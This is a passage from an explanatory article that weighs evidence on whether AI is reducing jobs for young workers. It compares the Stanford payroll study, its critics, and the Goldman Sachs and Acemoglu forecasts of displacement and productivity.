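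He has been less definite about the cause. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," he told Fortune (2026) in June. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was responsible.

### Did the decline start too early?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, think much of the decline in jobs for young workers came too early for AI to explain it. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in AI not being blamed, but their argument is serious. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. In that time, companies would have needed to decide that a new and unreliable chatbot could replace junior staff, build it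 into their systems and change their hiring. OpenAI did not launch its version of ChatGPT for large companies until August 2023.

They also examined 238 million job postings. Postings for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell sharply. Employment would have fallen later, as people left and companies didn't replace them.

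A general hiring freeze can also look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 people to 300, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The group aged 26 to 30 stays the same size, because the former 25-year-olds replace those who turn 31. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this effect, combined with a sharper hiring slowdown in exposed occupations, could produce the Stanford pattern without AI replacing anyone.

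Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, which is a good answer to the idea that a single shock in 2022 explains everything. Someone who missed out on a job at 22 in 2022 would now be about 26 and no longer in the youngest group, so something must still be holding hiring down. The researchers also checked whether the rate at which workers aged out of the group had changed, and found no meaningful difference.

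The reply doesn't show that AI caused the early part of the decline. The researchers' longer data series, which begins in 2018, shows that young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020. They had lost all of this by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and have since fallen about 17 points below the earlier level. The researchers argue that if this were only the end of a pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped once conditions returned to normal. That is reasonable, but the decline did not obviously speed up after ChatGPT's release. Losing 13 points in about two and a half years is roughly the same pace as losing 17 in about three and a half.

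Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel, and that junior postings had stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing mainly junior workers, one would expect junior postings to have fallen further. Their data end in August 2025, however, and the Burning Glass Institute's later figures show a below-average entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

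### Interest rates and over-hiring

Iscenko and Curto Millet's own explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, just as job postings peaked. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in these industries, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

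The Stanford researchers tested this with an existing measure of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI tended to be less sensitive to rates, because the most rate-sensitive ones include construction. Accounting for rates barely changed the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations, from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8.

This evidence is not decisive, because the measure is based on pre-2020 data and mainly reflects how rates affect goods-producing industries. The researchers acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. (Both sides cite a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues. The Google economists use its finding that rate increases hit workers with easily automated tasks harder.) The gap's continued growth after rates had stabilized and begun to fall is better evidence against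 interest rates as the main cause.

Over-hiring by technology companies is easier to test as an explanation. The results were similar when the researchers left out technology companies, or all computer occupations. This counts against both over-hiring in that industry and a 2022 change in US tax law that made software development more expensive as explanations. It does not rule out that companies in other industries hired too many young office workers after the pandemic.

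Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young employees may be less useful to a company when nobody is in the office to train them, and many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. Accounting for remote work reduced the Stanford estimate only slightly, to between 15 and 17 points. But a 2026 study of online professional profiles and job postings by Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the link between AI and junior hiring. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, but they found some evidence that it was higher in occupations with more remote work.

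Torsten Slok of Apollo made a broader objection in June 2026, according to Fortune. He argued that young people's trouble finding work is part of a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which companies neither recruit nor dismiss many people. Such a market is bound to be hardest on those who don't yet have a job. The Stanford data support his description, as both hiring and departures have fallen across ages and levels of AI exposure since 2022. But hiring of young people fell further in exposed occupations than in others, and a general slowdown in hiring doesn't explain that difference.

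### Graduates and other young workers

Many graduates blame AI for their trouble finding work. Irene Chang, an engineering graduate interviewed in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), had sent about 450 applications in roughly a year and had received about 19 interviews and no offers. But applicants like her can't tell whether an employer gave the work to AI, hired someone else or never had the money to fill the job.

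Young people without degrees are struggling too. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing unemployment of 4.8% for recent graduates, 7.4% for all workers aged 22 to 27, and 4% for workers of all ages. If AI were mainly destroying graduate jobs, it would be odd for recent graduates to have lower unemployment than their peers. Young workers also tend to suffer most in any slowdown, with or without a new technology.

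The Stanford researchers reply that exposure to AI doesn't depend on having a degree. Among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, employment grew in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed. In the 2026 version of their paper, the gap was visible for workers up to age 30. So AI could be part of why some young people without degrees are having trouble.

The same analysis weakens the study as evidence that AI is shutting graduates out. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, but the decline depended much less on how exposed the occupation was to AI. When the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline halved, from 18 points to 9, and was only weakly significant. In a second sample, which followed companies from 2021 instead of 2018, the estimate dropped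 from 19 points to 6 and was no longer significant.

There are two possible explanations for this. Something other than AI, such as the disruption of schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt the job market for educated young workers. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people acquire at college, in which case taking education into account removes part of AI's real effect. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, so the estimate should be a range, and the evidence at the lower end is fairly weak.

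### Other data

The ADP clients in the study are larger than the average American employer, and include more manufacturers and fewer restaurants and shops. The researchers compared their results with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey than the monthly one. From 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the survey, where the margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace much of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Even so, the difference is large enough to make it risky to apply the 19% figure to the whole country.

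Studies of companies' use of AI have reached conflicting results. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, October 2025) describes one study that found falling employment of young workers at US companies that had adopted AI, and another that found less entry-level hiring at British companies exposed to AI. In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in entry-level hiring between companies that used AI and those that did not. The US finding is also harder to interpret because the companies that adopted AI differed somewhat from the others beforehand.

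Chandar, who co-wrote the Stanford study, expected AI to have at most a minimal effect before he saw the payroll data. He now thinks it may have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring, though he accepts that others could reasonably want stronger proof. He suggests that an AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen businesses and compare their hiring with that of other businesses. Because chance would determine who got the discount, interest rates and pandemic over-hiring should affect both groups equally.

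## Whether exposure to AI will turn into lost jobs

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs often start with a large exposure figure and end with a much smaller number of lost jobs. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that 300 million jobs worldwide were exposed to automation by AI. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) repeated that figure but projected that AI would displace only 6–7% of US workers over about ten years. The two figures differ because of assumptions about cost, speed and new jobs, and economists disagree about all of them.

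### How Goldman Sachs gets from tasks to jobs

In 2023, Goldman's economists estimated how much of each occupation's work AI could do, weighting tasks by importance and complexity. According to the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, they then assumed that AI would probably replace a job if at least 50% of its weighted tasks were exposed, and assist the worker if 10% to 49% were. Under these assumptions, AI would probably replace 7% of US jobs and assist workers in another 63%.

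Goldman's 50% cutoff is a convenience. Very little changes for an employer when a job's score goes from 49% to 51%, but the forecast then counts the whole job as replaced instead of assisted. A lower cutoff gives a much bigger headline number. Peck's January article cited Anthropic's estimate that 49% of jobs could use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, but under Goldman's rule a job with only a quarter of its tasks exposed counts as assisted.

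Goldman's Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong used another method in January 2026, as Edwards (2026) reported in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*. They estimated that AI could automate tasks making up 25% of US work hours, but they based their displacement forecast on productivity. They assumed that AI would eventually raise labor productivity by 15%, then applied the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and job losses. They forecast that AI would displace 6–7% of jobs and that unemployment would peak about 0.6 percentage points higher, with a million more people out of work.

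By June, Briggs had raised the forecast to 9% of workers, or 15 million people, as he explained on a Goldman Sachs podcast. The assumed productivity gain was still 15%, so the increase seems to come from the historical relationship between productivity and displacement. The January forecast implied that each 1% of extra productivity displaced a little over 0.4% of workers, and the June forecast implied 0.6%. The forecast is rough, since that estimate changed so much in five months.

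How much unemployment rises depends on the pace of the losses as well as the total. Fifteen million people over ten years is 1.5 million a year. If each of them takes six months to find another job, about 750,000 are out of work at any one time, which adds roughly 0.4 points to the unemployment rate. If the same losses came within three years, 2.5 million would be out of work at any one time, adding about 1.5 points, and probably more, because they would all be competing for the same openings. Briggs expects the losses to add less than one point in any given year if they are spread out. Unemployment would reach 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, only if about 10 million more people were out of work at the same time.

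Briggs also expects the economy to create enough new jobs for everyone AI displaces. US employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million, and he argues that a 5% increase in job creation would be more than enough. The arithmetic roughly works, since 5% of 30 million is 1.5 million. But those extra jobs would exceed the current net gain of about a million a year, so the increase would be much harder to achieve than "5%" suggests, particularly when companies are hiring as little as they did in 2026.

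In their November 2026 outlook, Goldman's economists expect a "slightly softer low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" to last through 2027, with more displacement in later years (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). They added that the full effect might not appear until a recession, because in past recessions companies cut routine jobs sharply and never restored them. This is plausible, but it makes the forecast hard to check, because a quiet 2027 would be equally consistent with AI never displacing many people.

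### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects far smaller economic gains from AI. The calculation is in Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first released as a working paper in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, according to which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks that become cheaper multiplied by the average saving on them. In simplified form:

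productivity gain ≈ tasks exposed × share worth automating × labor cost saving × labor's share of costs

≈ 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, but Acemoglu assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks, AI saves 27% of the labor cost, and labor makes up 57% of the total cost. He therefore estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, compared with the 15% that Goldman expects once companies have fully adopted AI.

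This is a forecast of productivity, not a count of jobs. Nor is the 4.6%, because people whose tasks AI takes over may spend the time on other work. A small productivity gain also doesn't mean that few people will lose their jobs, so it is possible to be pessimistic about both. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. If the kiosks are only slightly cheaper than the cashiers, prices barely fall, customers have little extra to spend elsewhere, and little new work appears for the three people who lost their jobs.

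Two of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The 27% is an average from early experiments with call center workers and people doing writing tasks. The 23% comes from MIT research on computer vision (software that interprets images), so it may be a poor guide to what companies can profitably do with a chatbot or an AI agent.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with a productivity effect of 175% instead of 27% and gets a gain of 19.9%. This overcorrects, because it omits the 23% and so assumes that companies will use AI for every exposed task. It also treats a 175% increase in output as a 175% cost saving, though nobody can save more than 100% of a cost. A worker who produces 175% more per hour cuts the labor cost of each unit by about 64%. Correcting both errors gives a gain of about 1.7%, which is more than double Acemoglu's figure but far below 19.9%.

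Higher exposure doesn't guarantee a large effect, either. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that 40% of labor income is potentially exposed to automation, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. It still forecasts that AI will raise productivity and GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

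### What Acemoglu expects for jobs

Acemoglu thinks AI has displaced few workers so far. In August 2026 he said there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and that employment in customer service had barely changed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). But he admitted in July that AI's acceleration around the start of the year had surprised him.

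He does expect limited net job losses. On the Goldman podcast in June, he forecast losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years, with slightly more layoffs or slower hiring as early as 2027. He considers customer service and back-office staff the most vulnerable, and estimates that there are eight or nine million of them. Over 10 to 15 years, he expects bigger losses if companies keep investing mainly in AI that replaces people.

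Acemoglu's 2–4% and Goldman's 9% measure different things. Goldman's figure counts everyone who has to find a new job, and Briggs expects them all to find one eventually. Acemoglu's is the loss that remains after subtracting the new jobs. So despite his lower figure, Acemoglu, the economist best known for doubting AI's benefits, is more pessimistic about employment than Goldman, which expects productivity to rise by 15%.

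Even careful reporting can blur the difference between exposure and displacement. In the Washington Post newsletter *AI & Tech Brief*, Guggenheim (2026) wrote that Acemoglu considered 10% job displacement within a decade likely. In the interview, Acemoglu said that AI could *do* 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. He also called Amodei's forecast unrealistic, but his version of it, up to half of all entry-level positions "within a couple of years", was broader and faster than what Amodei predicted.

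### The July open letter

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford payroll study, was one of the organizers. Within days the statement had almost 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

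Acemoglu signed the statement, which is consistent with his prediction of a 0.7% productivity gain because it describes what AI may do, not what it will do. He has also long supported its call to steer the technology. He told Axios in *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026) that a "replacing humans agenda" had taken hold among AI researchers, although other approaches were available. He objects to where the investment goes. Companies can use AI to replace workers in routine jobs without a large gain in productivity, and he thinks the job losses will grow if nobody changes course.

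The statement is vague enough for people with very different expectations to sign. Another of its organizers, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, takes seriously the possibility that AI will become better than people at every task. "We are driving in the fog," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026). The number of signatures therefore shows that economists are worried about displacement, but not that they expect it.

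John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine, and said such steering had destroyed nuclear power. This is a fair objection to telling companies what kind of AI to build. It is weaker against collecting better data or helping people who lose their jobs, which would be useful even if the forecasts turned out wrong.

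As an alternative, Acemoglu favors what he, David Autor and Simon Johnson call pro-worker AI, meaning AI that makes human skills more valuable. They set out the idea in The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), the paper behind the February Axios article. Axios cited their example of a voice chatbot that let delivery workers with hearing loss in China perform as well as their colleagues. The example shows that such tools can exist, but not that governments could shift a whole industry towards them. The economists suggest more federal research grants and an end to tax rules that favor buying machines over hiring people.

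Axios had quoted Acemoglu on the same theme two years earlier, in *How to make AI "pro worker"* (2024). It is unclear whether Peck wrote any of the three Axios articles that quote him.

### How far apart economists are

In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, with answers weighted by confidence, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). But more than half thought AI would reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers.

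Karger and colleagues, who include researchers at the Chicago Fed and the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to find out where the disagreement comes from. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of very accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public. Each respondent estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, then forecast the economy in each.

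- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers.

On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, according to a summary of the study by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected unemployment of about 6%, lower than after the 2008 financial crisis and far below Amodei's range.

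This forecast is surprisingly calm given the scenario behind it. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, so the economists were imagining a world in which AI could replace every clerical worker at no extra cost. They expected companies to do this slowly, and some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. But they were not confident, and their 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

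The researchers found that people disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Suppose two economists both give the rapid scenario a 14% chance and both expect 60% labor force participation otherwise. If one expects 58% participation in the rapid scenario and the other expects 48%, their overall forecasts differ by 1.4 points, even though they agree about the technology. Better AI models alone are therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement.

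The pace of progress still matters. The survey closed in February 2026, soon after the acceleration that surprised Acemoglu, so economists might well give the rapid scenario a higher probability now. Tests of AI on realistic work were also hard to interpret that spring, because their results pointed to very different conclusions about how close AI was to replacing people. Tawil reports that expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as at least equal to a professional's in 83% of cases, on tasks that took people about seven hours. On freelance projects that take several days, the best system matched the human standard only about 4% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken both systems.

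Neil Thompson of MIT expects adopting AI to take much longer than improving the models. He explained on the Goldman podcast that a company has to give an AI system all the information a task requires, which may include private medical records, and that the finished system must still be cheaper than a person. Martha Gimbel, one of the economists behind the Yale study, gave hospitals as an example of slow adoption, since many kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them. But AI may spread faster than electricity or computers did. Nearly one in five companies had used it in the previous two weeks, according to Census Bureau data cited in the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

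Economists also disagree about whether AI will replace workers or help them, and the answer depends partly on which tasks it takes over. Thompson gave the example of satellite navigation, which took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the work, so there are now more drivers and they earn less. Spell checkers took over the easiest part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders with higher pay. Both jobs could have the same exposure score. The score can also miss later changes, since Goldman now lists proofreaders among the workers AI could replace entirely.

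Molly Kinder, who worked on the Yale study with Gimbel, told the Times that she no longer knew of anything a college student could do for her team that Claude couldn't. Scattered decisions like hers would not show up in the national figures the study used.

The hardest question is whether new work will appear in time. Briggs relies on the past 80 years, when, he says, new positions created by technology accounted for about 85% of job growth. Acemoglu divides the same history into two periods. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, new work appeared faster than machines eliminated old work, and wages grew even faster than productivity. Since the late 1970s, new work has mostly appeared more slowly than old work has disappeared, and men without college degrees have suffered lower employment and stagnant or falling wages. For Acemoglu's forecast of limited net losses to come true, the pattern of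 the second period would only have to repeat itself in office work.
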